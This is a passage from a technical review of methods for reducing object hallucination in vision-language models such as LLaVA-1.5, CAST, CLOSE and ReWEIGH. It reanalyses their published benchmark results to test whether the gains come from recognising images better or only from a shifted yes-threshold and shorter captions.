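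The last column below shows the recall that changing only the threshold would give at each correction's false-positive rate. It comes from interpolating on the z-scale through the points for the original model and uniform suppression.

| Correction | F1 | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall from a threshold change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.822 | 86.6% | 78.3% | 12.1% | – |
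| Uniform suppression | 0.811 | 92.2% | 72.5% | 6.1% | – |
| Small CLIP, weaker setting | 0.817 | 90.7% | 74.3% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Small CLIP, stronger setting | 0.810 | 92.8% | 71.9% | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| Large CLIP | 0.816 | 90.3% | 74.5% | 8.0% | 74.7% |
| Entropy of the answer | 0.816 | 90.2% | 74.5% | 8.1% | 74.8% |
| Object name against whole image | 0.817 | 90.2% | 74.5% | 8.1% | 74.8% |
| Size of the "yes" score | 0.815 | 89.8% | 74.7% | 8.5% | 75.2% |
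| CLIP summary feature | 0.815 | 89.6% | 74.6% | 8.6% | 75.3% |
| VCD-style noise | 0.817 | 90.1% | 74.4% | 8.2% | 74.9% |

All nine corrections raised precision (by 3.1 to 6.2 points), lowered recall (by 3.6 to 6.3 points) and lowered F1. The differences in F1 between them are too small to matter, and some of the printed F1 scores differ by up to 0.002 from what precision and recall imply. More importantly, every correction has almost the same recall as a threshold change. The eight that use some information about the question gained practically nothing from it.

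The signals separated correct "yes" answers from hallucinations less well than the model's own margin did. The best match between the object's name and any part of the image, according to the large CLIP model, separated the two groups by 0.40 standard deviations. The margin separates them by about 1.5, a figure calculated from the means and spreads in the paper. The model paid slightly more attention to the image when it was wrong than when it was right, perhaps because difficult cases draw more attention. This correlation doesn't prove that increasing attention to the image is useless, but it makes attention a poor guide to which answers to correct.

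How much recall is lost when the threshold changes depends on the slope, which is 0.49 on the line through the original model and uniform suppression. We can also estimate the slope from the reported margins by dividing their standard deviation for absent objects (about 0.98) by that for present objects (about 1.54), which gives 0.63.

A method's results can be compared with these values by calculating a break-even slope:

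**break-even slope = fall in z(recall) ÷ fall in z(false-positive rate)**

At this slope, a threshold change alone would have produced the same result. The method kept more recall than a threshold change would have only if the model's actual slope is higher, and it kept less if the slope is lower.

### Moving attention away from the system prompt

In each layer of a language model, attention heads combine information from earlier tokens, using weights that add up to 1. Much of this weight often goes to the start marker and the standard instructions in the system prompt, which come before the image and contain little useful information. Earlier studies found that these tokens receive over 70% of the weight in many cases. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves too little attention for the image and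 the question, so the model defaults to "yes".

Their method sets the system weights to zero in the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers and gives the freed attention to the image and the question in proportion to what they already had:

new weight of a part = old weight + system weight × old weight ÷ (image weight + question weight)

If the system prompt had 70% of the attention, the image 20% and the question 10%, the image would now get 66.7% and the question 33.3%.

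The researchers tested the method on six benchmarks that pair similar questions with opposite answers. For example, BEAF digitally removes objects from photographs, and Winoground uses captions that differ only in word order. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly.

| Benchmark | Correct share of "yes" | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Paired accuracy | Break-even slope |
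|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34.1% | 44.7% → 32.6% | 83.7% → 88.4% | 78.6% → 84.7% | 0.85 |
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% → 59.6% | 45.6% → 53.3% | 9.8% → 19.1% | 0.97 |
| NaturalBench | 50.0% | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 21.6% → 34.6% | 1.18 |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0% | 92.0% → 85.7% | 57.5% → 62.8% | 15.2% → 25.9% | 1.14 |
| Winoground | 50.0% | 95.4% → 75.4% | 53.4% → 57.9% | 7.4% → 19.5% | 1.35 |
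| MME | 50.0% | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 30.8% → 21.5% | 1.20 |

Accuracy rose on the five benchmarks where the model had said "yes" too often and fell on MME, where it already said "yes" too rarely. A threshold change would do the same. (MME's paired scores must cover a different set of questions, because 79% accuracy on complete pairs would give a paired accuracy of at least 58%.)

Chan and colleagues explain the MME results differently. They suggest that system attention encourages the model to rely on a coarse impression of its inputs, which helps it recognise a landmark or a film poster but not compare fine details. As evidence, they show that the internal representations of image and text become less similar after the redistribution. This confirms that the model changes internally, but not that it uses finer details to answer.

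Paired accuracy improved substantially, but it also depends on the threshold. On NaturalBench, the redistribution lowered recall from 95.9% to 82.7% and the false-positive rate from 75.5% to 50.7%. If the margins vary equally whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", raising the original model's threshold to reach the same false-positive rate would have left recall at 85.7%, slightly better than the redistribution. The redistribution would do better only if the margins varied more when the right answer is "no", which is the opposite of the pattern in the audit.

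Most of the correct answers in HallusionBench are "no", so a program that always answered "no" would be right 57.8% of the time, more often than LLaVA-1.5-7B with redistributed attention.

On POPE, the method improved accuracy only on the adversarial split, where the original model leaned towards "yes".

| POPE split | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.7% → 42.0% | 90.4% → 88.7% | 90.1% → 80.7% | 9.3% → 3.3% |
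| Popular | 52.1% → 42.9% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 90.1% → 80.7% | 14.1% → 5.1% |
| Adversarial | 57.9% → 45.5% | 82.2% → 85.1% | 90.1% → 80.6% | 25.7% → 10.4% |

The break-even slopes are 0.82, 0.75 and 0.70, all above the audit's two estimates. If those estimates apply here, a threshold change would have kept more recall at the same hallucination rate.

The experiments are more convincing as an explanation of the yes-bias. Removing system attention without giving it to the other inputs barely changed the yes-rates, so the redistribution matters. Giving all of it to the question worked better on most benchmarks than giving it all to the image. On HallusionBench, the yes-rate fell from 89.8% to 39.1% when the question received the attention and to 65.8% when the image did. PAI, an existing method that increases attention to the image, changed the yes-rate by at most about one percentage point on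 each of the six benchmarks. These results are evidence against the idea that too little attention to the image is the main cause of yes-bias in this model.

However, they don't show better recognition. Moving system attention to the question lowered the yes-rate most on HallusionBench. It also gave the highest accuracy on four of the five benchmarks with too many "yes" answers, but the lowest accuracy on MME, 61.3%.

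### Reading the answer from another layer

A language model normally calculates its logits from the output of its last layer. The same calculation also works on earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, use it to choose which layer should supply the answer. For each layer, they calculate an energy score:

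energy = −log(sum of exp(logit) over all tokens)

The method takes the answer from the layer with the lowest energy. Researchers usually use this score to detect unfamiliar inputs, but here the idea is that low energy indicates a reliable representation of the image and the question. The second-last layer usually has the lowest score, so in practice the method mostly reads the answer one layer early. This could reorder the margins as well as shift them, because the last layer may affect some questions more than others.

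Unlike many papers on decoding, this one compares its method with greedy decoding and reports yes-rates. The table shows some of the results for LLaVA-1.5. The false-positive rates are calculated from recall and yes-rate.

| Questions | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | 89.4% → 87.5% | 49.6% → 40.7% | 89.0% → 78.2% | 10.3% → 3.2% |
| MSCOCO, adversarial | 79.1% → 82.9% | 59.8% → 45.2% | 88.9% → 78.1% | 30.7% → 12.3% |
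| GQA, random | 85.8% → 89.4% | 60.2% → 48.4% | 96.0% → 87.7% | 24.5% → 9.0% |
| GQA, adversarial | 69.4% → 79.6% | 76.6% → 58.1% | 96.0% → 87.7% | 57.1% → 28.5% |

Accuracy rose most where the model had been most biased towards "yes" and fell on MSCOCO's random split, where the original yes-rate was almost exactly right. LLaVA-1.5's largest gain was 10.2 points, on GQA's adversarial split. If the model's scores are equally spread for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", moving the original threshold to match the intervention's false-positive rate of 28.5% would give a recall of 84.2% and an accuracy of 77.9%. The threshold would then account for about 8.4 of the 10.2 points.

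The rest could come from unequal spreads. The break-even slopes for LLaVA-1.5 range from 0.68 to 0.95 across the nine combinations of image collection and split. These are ordinary values, and all are higher than the audit's estimates of 0.49 and 0.63, so a plain threshold change may have done as well or better.

A comparison with the audit's baseline supports the same conclusion. With energy-guided decoding, LLaVA-1.5 had a recall of about 78% on all three MSCOCO splits and false-positive rates of 3.2%, 6.6% and 12.3%. In the audit, LLaVA-1.5-7B without any correction had nearly the same results, with a recall of 78% to 79% and false-positive rates of 2.9%, 7.5% and 12.1%. The two teams may have used different prompts, which can change the yes-rate by as much as the method did.

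Liu and colleagues also tested two other models. One of them, InstructBLIP, already had a slightly low yes-rate of 47.0% on MSCOCO's random split. Energy-guided decoding lowered it to 38.6%, and accuracy fell from 90.2% to 86.8%.

The results for mPLUG-Owl2 are more promising. On MSCOCO's adversarial split, energy-guided decoding raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 84.5%. Recall fell from 92.8% to 78.8%, but the false-positive rate fell from 45.2% to 9.8%. Assuming equal spreads, no threshold would have raised the original model's accuracy above about 79%. The break-even slopes on the three MSCOCO splits are between 0.53 and 0.56, so the method improved recognition if the model's actual slope is higher. The slope can't be calculated from the published figures, but these results are the best evidence for energy-guided decoding.

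### How CAST steers attention heads

Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, start from the observation that LLaVA-1.5-7B pays more attention to an image when the prompt asks for a description. In a test on 1,000 photographs, about 66% of the attention heads gave the image more weight for a caption request than for another question about the image. CAST tries to produce the same state when the user asks an ordinary question. It has three steps:

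1. The researchers take 1,000 questions and pair each with a request for a caption. For every attention head, they train a classifier to tell from the head's output which of the two prompts the model received. They keep the 100 heads with the most accurate classifiers.
2. For each of these heads, they calculate the average difference between its output for caption requests and its output for ordinary questions. This difference is a vector, a list of numbers.
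3. When the model answers a new question, they multiply each vector by 1.5 and add it to the output of its head.

The vectors are the same for every question, but their effect on the margin can vary because later layers process them together with the image and text. Calculating a new vector for each question made the model 80% slower and gave 83.6% accuracy on POPE's adversarial split, compared with 84.3% for the fixed vectors. As with VCD and SID, an average correction worked better than individual ones.

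The paper reports that CAST raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.3% to 89.9% on the random split, from 81.9% to 88.3% on the popular split, and from 79.0% to 84.3% on the adversarial split. The researchers chose the number of heads and the strength of 1.5 based on accuracy on the adversarial questions, so the adversarial result may be slightly too high.

CAST's baseline used random sampling instead of greedy decoding. Its recall and false-positive rate on the adversarial split, 72.8% and 14.8%, match those of the sampled baseline in Leng and colleagues' VCD paper, so the figures may come from there. Yin and colleagues measured 83.6% accuracy on this split with greedy decoding and no intervention. Against that baseline, CAST's gain would be 0.7 points instead of 5.3, although the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

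Accuracy and F1 also show that CAST doesn't always reduce hallucinations. The rates below are calculated from those two scores averaged over POPE's splits, so they are approximate.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 86.7% → 88.0% | 80% → 84% | 7% → 8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.5% → 89.9% | 83% → 90% | 6% → 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.4% → 89.0% | 85% → 87% | 11% → 9% |

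On Qwen2-VL-7B, the hallucination rate rose by about two thirds while accuracy improved. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the newest of the three, improved on both types of question, which no threshold change can do. CAST may have improved recognition, or it may have made the margins larger and the sampled answers less random. In the second case, greedy decoding would bring some of the same benefit.

### A matched comparison for CAST

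For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Li and colleagues also published confusion matrices for two splits as evidence that CAST reduces yes-bias. With 1,500 present and 1,500 absent objects in each split, the counts are:

| Split | True positives | False positives | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1,360 → 1,277 | 274 → 120 | 54.5% → 46.6% |
| Random | 1,340 → 1,290 | 197 → 83 | 51.2% → 45.8% |

This baseline has an accuracy of 86.2% on the popular split, while the baseline in the main results has 81.9%. This one is biased toward "yes", but the main baseline's accuracy and F1 imply a yes-rate of about 41%, which is a bias toward "no". In the main comparison, CAST therefore made the model say "yes" more often. The claim that CAST reduces yes-bias depends on the baseline.

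The matrices still allow a comparison of recall at the same false-positive rate. On the popular split, CAST has a false-positive rate of 8.0% and a recall of 85.1%. The original model's rates are 18.3% (z = −0.91) and 90.7% (z = 1.32). Lowering its false-positive rate to 8.0% (z = −1.41) lowers z by 0.50. With a slope of 1, z(recall) also falls by 0.50, to 0.82, which gives a recall of 79.4%, below CAST's. With a slope of 0.5, z(recall) falls by only 0.25, which gives a recall of 85.8%, slightly above CAST's.

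| | Recall, popular split | Recall, random split |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 85.1% | 86.0% |
| Original model at CAST's false-positive rate, slope 1 | 79.4% | 77.9% |
| Original model at CAST's false-positive rate, slope 0.63 | 84.3% | 82.8% |
| Original model at CAST's false-positive rate, slope 0.5 | 85.8% | 84.3% |

Only the CAST row contains measurements. The other rows are estimates. The slopes of 0.63 and 0.5 come from the audit, which ran a compressed version of the model on the adversarial split, so the slope could be different here.

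On the popular split, CAST recognises 86 more present objects than the original model if the spreads are equal, but about 10 fewer if the slope is 0.5. On the random split, it gains 1.7 points even at a slope of 0.5.

The difference between the splits is probably noise, because they contain the same questions about present objects. The original model answered yes to 1,360 of these questions in one run and 1,340 in the other. Greedy decoding would normally give nearly the same count twice, so these matrices probably also come from sampled answers. Averaging the recalls gives break-even slopes of about 0.44 and 0.46. CAST would then be ahead by roughly half a percentage point at a slope of 0.5 and two points at 0.63. Each recall has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

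### What about training?

Li and colleagues also compared CAST with two methods that retrain LLaVA-1.5-7B to prefer accurate text over hallucinated text. Accuracy on the random, popular and adversarial splits was 86.0%, 85.1% and 82.9% for HADPO, and 86.4%, 85.5% and 83.2% for HALVA. All six figures are above the sampled baseline but slightly below Yin and colleagues' greedy results for the original model. The comparison doesn't include yes-rates or F1 scores for either method on POPE, so it can't show whether the training changed the threshold, the model's sensitivity or both.

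Two training results from earlier, mPLUG-Owl's after tuning on LRV-Instruction and LLaVA-1.5-7B's with the best Obliviate setting, are harder to attribute to the threshold.

Most methods don't produce such a clear result. When recall and the false-positive rate both fall, one confusion matrix per system isn't enough to tell whether recognition improved or the threshold rose. That depends on how much recall falls with the false-positive rate when only the threshold changes, which the matrices don't show. For CAST, researchers could settle the question by running LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without the vectors under greedy decoding, saving the margin for every question, and comparing recall at the same false-positive rate.

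## Does the same problem affect free-form captions?

The operating point for free-form captions is how many objects the model mentions, rather than a single threshold for "yes". A model that names only the two most obvious objects in a photograph will rarely hallucinate, but it will leave out most of the scene. Naming more objects covers more of the image but produces more mistakes. A method can therefore lower the hallucination rate of captions by making the model mention fewer objects.

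Many methods remove real objects from captions along with hallucinated ones. But some recent results, especially those for CLOSE and ReWEIGH, are hard to explain by shorter or more cautious captions alone.

### How benchmarks score captions

*ReWEIGH the Evidence* (Jeong, Choi and Yu, 2026) describes the usual procedure for the CHAIR metric. A model receives 500 MSCOCO photographs with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." A script picks out the object words from each description, maps synonyms to the dataset's object classes, and compares them with the annotators' labels and captions. AMBER, another benchmark, uses 1,004 images with its own object lists, so its scores aren't comparable with CHAIR scores on MSCOCO.

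| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sentence-level CHAIR | Share of captions with at least one hallucinated object |
| Object-level CHAIR | Share of object mentions that are hallucinated |
| Object recall | Share of the objects in the images that the captions mention |
| Hal (AMBER) | Share of captions with at least one hallucination |
| Cover (AMBER) | Share of the annotated objects that the captions mention |

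Despite its name, sentence-level CHAIR counts whole captions. Neither it nor object-level CHAIR is a false-positive rate, because the model writes a caption rather than answering questions about a fixed list of absent objects. Object-level CHAIR is closer to one minus precision.

The hallucination rate for captions depends heavily on how it is measured. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) counted each object once per image and found that 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B named 1,232 real objects and 431 hallucinated ones, or 25.9% of the total. Object-level CHAIR was 14.0%, because it counts repeated mentions and the captions repeated real objects more often than hallucinated ones. Sentence-level CHAIR was 50.0%. Treating each of MSCOCO's 80 classes as a yes/no question about each photograph gives a false-positive rate of about 1.1%.

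F1 scores for captions also depend on how F1 is defined. Wang and Lai calculate it from recall and one minus object-level CHAIR, which gives 82.9 for these captions. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.0 for the same model with greedy decoding. If each object is counted once, Wang and Lai's F1 is also 77.0, so the gap of almost six points comes from the definition.

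### Halving CHAIR by deleting doubtful objects

Suppose ten photographs contain 30 objects. A model's captions mention 24 of them and six objects that aren't there, each once. Two captions have two hallucinations each, and two others have one each. A filter then deletes the ten mentions with the lowest confidence, which are four hallucinations and six real objects. The two remaining hallucinations are in different captions.

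| | Original captions | Ten least confident mentions deleted | Ten random mentions deleted (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects mentioned | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Hallucinated objects | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Sentence-level CHAIR | 40% | 20% | 31% |
| Object-level CHAIR | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Recall | 80% | 60% | 53% |

Both CHAIR scores halve, although the filter uses only the model's existing confidence and adds no information about the images. Even random deletion lowers sentence-level CHAIR, because a caption with fewer objects has fewer chances to contain an error. Random deletion leaves object-level CHAIR at about 20%, so improving that score requires some ability to rank the mentions, which the original model may already have.

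### Six methods on three models

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested whether published methods reduce hallucinations by making captions less informative, which they call risk suppression. They applied six methods to the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. VCD and M3ID are contrastive, AGLA and CAAC adjust how the model uses its attention to the image, and CEI and AFTER change the model's internal activations. Each cell below gives sentence-level CHAIR, then recall.

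| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% / 64.7% | 46.6% / 79.6% | 50.8% / 75.7% |
| VCD | 42.6% / 69.9% | 53.8% / 80.0% | 59.2% / 74.8% |
| M3ID | 40.8% / 65.2% | 56.2% / 82.2% | 69.8% / 74.0% |
| CAAC | 30.0% / 64.8% | 38.2% / 74.4% | 38.6% / 72.8% |
| CEI | 30.6% / 64.5% | 31.0% / 68.6% | 30.4% / 69.2% |
| AGLA | 29.6% / 59.4% | 55.2% / 78.2% | 51.0% / 72.4% |
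| AFTER | 25.8% / 62.9% | 39.6% / 76.5% | 30.6% / 69.4% |

For LLaVA-NeXT, methods with fewer hallucinations tended to describe less. Sentence-level CHAIR had a correlation of 0.73 with recall, and AMBER's Hal had a correlation of 0.70 with Cover. With VCD, LLaVA-NeXT mentioned more real objects but also hallucinated more. The earlier comparisons with greedy decoding also found more hallucinations in captions produced with VCD.

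Each correlation is calculated from seven points, one for the original model and one for each of six methods. With seven independent points, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.96, so neither result is conclusive alone. The other two models support the pattern on CHAIR, with correlations of 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP in the paper's table. On AMBER, the correlation is 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.20 for InstructBLIP.

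CAAC and CEI, which Fazli helped develop, lowered sentence-level CHAIR by about three points on LLaVA-NeXT and kept recall almost unchanged. This gain is small, given that each CHAIR score has a standard error of about two points with 500 captions. On LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both methods reduced hallucinations much more, but recall fell by 2.9 to 11.0 points.

A correlation between methods also can't show whether any one of them beats the original model at the same recall. On AMBER, CAAC lowered LLaVA-1.5's Hal from 31.3% to 23.0%, while Cover fell only from 48.7% to 48.3%. This could be a real improvement, or the original model's last few mentions could be so unreliable that removing them barely lowers Cover.

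The researchers used each method's default settings instead of tuning them for each model. AGLA's code also sampled its answers, while the baseline used greedy decoding. Better settings might move some of the points. The results may also differ on larger or newer models.

Fazli and colleagues also tested the methods on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions on perception, reasoning, science and mathematics. No method improved the overall score on more than one of the three models. Accuracy on fine-grained perception fell in 14 of 18 cases. AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points but lowered its science score by 10.4.

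These results are weak evidence about captions. Each category has only 250 questions, so each score has a standard error of almost three points. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and the original LLaVA-1.5 got 25.2% in science and 19.6% in mathematics. Most changes in the overall score were under two points. However, MMStar does show that fewer hallucinations in captions didn't consistently improve results on other visual tasks.

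### Caption length

Song and colleagues limited how many tokens LLaVA-1.5-7B could write with greedy decoding.

| Token limit | Sentence-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 21.3% | 6.6% | 74.5 |
| 128 | 46.9% | 13.3% | 77.0 |
| 256 | 47.9% | 13.6% | 77.0 |

Doubling the caption limit from 64 to 128 tokens more than doubled sentence-level CHAIR but raised F1 by only 2.5 points. Doubling the limit again changed little, probably because most captions ended before 128 tokens.

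Sentence-level CHAIR rises with length even if each mention is equally reliable. If every mention has an independent error probability *e*, a caption with *n* mentions contains at least one hallucination with probability:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

At an error probability of 5%, this gives 14% for three mentions and 40% for ten. Object-level CHAIR would stay at 5% in both cases, but in the experiment it doubled as well, so the later mentions must have been less reliable. Wang and Lai also found that hallucinations concentrate towards the end of captions.

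The 64-token limit alone gave a lower sentence-level CHAIR than Song and colleagues' own method, which scored 24.2%, or any of the four other mitigation methods they tested at 512 tokens. But their method had a higher F1 than the short captions, 76.6 against 74.5, so it kept more useful content than stopping early did.

Length is a poor measure of how much a caption covers. In experiments by Fazli and colleagues, AFTER made LLaVA-NeXT's captions 25% longer, but their recall fell. AGLA left the average length unchanged at 173 tokens but lowered recall by more than five points. Researchers should therefore compare captions at equal recall, and use length only as one way to change recall.

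### Comparing captions at equal recall

Matched comparisons work for captions too. A researcher can vary a method's strength or the caption length, plot hallucinations against recall, and compare systems at equal recall.

Song and colleagues provide enough settings to try this. Their method, SAE, measures how widely attention is spread over different kinds of object. It then pushes heads whose attention is scattered towards the image regions that the heads respond to most strongly on average. The parameter λ sets how strong this push is.

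| Setting on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Sentence-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 47.9% | 13.6% | 78.1% |
| SAE, λ = 0.3 | 40.4% | 11.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE, λ = 0.4 | 40.2% | 12.1% | 75.1% |
| SAE, λ = 0.5 | 24.2% | 5.9% | 68.2% |
| SAE, λ = 0.6 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 37.8% |
| SAE, λ = 0.7 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |

At the highest strength, hallucinations almost disappear because the captions mention fewer than one in ten of the objects. Song and colleagues call this under-generation and chose a default strength of 0.5.

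At that default, SAE has lower CHAIR scores than two other attention methods, VAR and PAI, but also lower recall. Interpolating between SAE's results at 0.4 and 0.5 gives an estimate of its CHAIR scores at the other methods' recall.

| Recall | Method | Sentence-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.2% | VAR | 25.3% | 6.5% |
| | SAE (estimated) | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| 70.8% | PAI | 30.1% | 8.8% |
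| | SAE (estimated) | 30.2% | 8.2% |

SAE's advantage over VAR disappears, and SAE is about level with PAI. The CHAIR scores change a lot between the two settings, so a straight line between them gives only a rough estimate. Running SAE at a few strengths between 0.4 and 0.5 would give a better one.

The original model needs a curve too. Researchers can produce one by stopping its captions after different numbers of tokens, or by removing the objects it is least confident about, as in the example with ten photographs. Either curve would show how many hallucinations a developer could avoid without the new method.

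### CLOSE and the model's own self-check

Wang and Lai's method, CLOSE, checks each new object while the model writes. It works in three steps:

1. When the caption names an object, the program separately asks the model "Is there a [object] in this image?" and reads the probability of "yes". A small classifier, the scorer, also estimates the risk from the model's internal activations. It learns from unlabelled images.
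2. CLOSE combines the two by rank, with a weight of 0.7 for the self-check and 0.3 for the scorer. It refuses the object if the combined risk is among the highest 20%, for example, of those in its memory.
3. After a refusal, it goes back to the point before the object, bans the word and lets the model continue.

A threshold set as a quantile is easier to transfer between models than one set as a fixed probability. Refusing 35% of mentions with the self-check requires a probability threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

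Wang and Lai also tested the self-check and the scorer separately at the same quantiles. The hallucination counts below exclude three kinds of scoring error, such as counting "seated" as a seat or "no dog" as a dog. The strict setting rejects 50% of mentions for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 35% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Setting | LLaVA-1.5-7B, real objects | LLaVA-1.5-7B, hallucinations | Qwen3-VL-8B, real objects | Qwen3-VL-8B, hallucinations |
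|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,232 | 422 | 1,212 | 313 |
| Scorer only, 20% | 1,151 | 216 | 1,128 | 121 |
| Self-check only, 20% | 1,176 | 204 | 1,165 | 84 |
| CLOSE, 20% | 1,198 | 177 | 1,173 | 67 |
| Self-check only, strict | 821 | 17 | 1,018 | 21 |
| CLOSE, strict | 826 | 13 | 1,027 | 14 |

At 20%, CLOSE removed 58% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinations, and the captions contained 2.8% fewer real objects. The strict setting removed 97% of the hallucinations, but the captions contained 33% fewer real objects.

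Compared with the self-check alone, adding the scorer at 20% left 27 fewer hallucinations and 22 more real objects on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the improvement can't come from deleting more objects. Interpolating between CLOSE's results at 20% and 30% gives about 156 hallucinations at 1,176 real objects, while the self-check alone leaves 204 at the same number of real objects. The scorer therefore removes roughly another quarter of the hallucinations the self-check leaves. Under the strict setting, it makes little difference.

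Most of the improvement comes from asking the model about the objects in its own caption. When asked separately, the models answered "no" for between 44% and 62% of the objects they had hallucinated. The self-check uses information that the model didn't use when it wrote the caption.

Short captions are unlikely to do as well as CLOSE. With each object counted once, CLOSE at 30% has an F1 of 80.7 and a sentence-level CHAIR of 16.2%, while the 64-token limit in Song and colleagues' experiment gave an F1 of 74.5 and a CHAIR of 21.3%. The two teams used different photographs, but their greedy baselines had the same F1 and similar CHAIR scores.

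CLOSE also did well against VGD, a similar method that learns from labelled mentions. On AMBER with LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLOSE had about half the Hal of VGD (9.6% against 19.1%) and nearly the same Cover (50.3% against 50.8%). The VGD figures come from another paper, but the original model scored nearly the same in both papers, so the comparison is close to matched.

The strongest reason for caution is that CLOSE normally checks only the objects on the benchmark's list, and the benchmark counts only those objects. Wang and Lai had Claude Opus 5.5 judge all the nouns in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions for 500 AMBER images. CLOSE removed every hallucination on the official list, but hallucinations outside it rose from 153 to 210, because the model sometimes replaced a banned object with another that wasn't in the image. In one MSCOCO caption, it replaced a non-existent toaster with a non-existent blender.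 Extending the check to a larger vocabulary reduced the total number of hallucinations from 312 to 9, but also removed 24% of the real objects.

Scoring errors can also hide an improvement. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the CHAIR script originally counted 440 hallucinations, of which 127 were miscounts. Under the strict setting, it still counted 137, but 123 of those were miscounts. The official sentence-level CHAIR score was still 24.4%, but it fell to 2.6% without the miscounts.

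### Choosing the setting on separate images

Jeong and colleagues' method, ReWEIGH, changes word scores as the model writes. It applies the logit lens to the parts of the sequence that represent the image and records how highly a candidate word ranks at each one. If the word has less support than it usually does, ReWEIGH lowers its score by up to a fixed maximum.

The researchers chose the layer and the maximum penalty for each model by comparing 18 combinations on 500 MSCOCO training images, using object-level CHAIR, recall and F1. Considering recall as well as CHAIR makes it less likely that the chosen setting scores well just because its captions mention fewer objects. They then tested that setting, unchanged, on 500 validation images. They used a further 500 unlabelled images to measure each word's usual level of support.

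| Model | Object-level CHAIR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.6% → 12.7% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 8.7% → 7.8% | 64.8% → 63.7% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 14.0% → 12.5% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.6% → 7.5% | 58.2% → 58.7% |

On InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, hallucinations fell while recall stayed level or rose slightly, so greater caution can't easily explain the drop. On the two LLaVA models, part of the reduction may come from captions that mention fewer objects. Jeong and colleagues chose the ReWEIGH setting by judgement rather than by matching recall exactly. Their comparison with rival methods is also uneven, because they tuned ReWEIGH for each model but ran the other methods with their published defaults.

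A control experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B better supports the claim that ReWEIGH uses the image. The researchers ran the same procedure but gave each photograph the evidence from a different one. This mismatched evidence lowered sentence-level CHAIR from 52.6% to 50.2%, while the normal method lowered it to 44.8%. It also reduced F1 below that of the original model. About two thirds of the normal method's reduction in CHAIR therefore depended on evidence from the right photograph.
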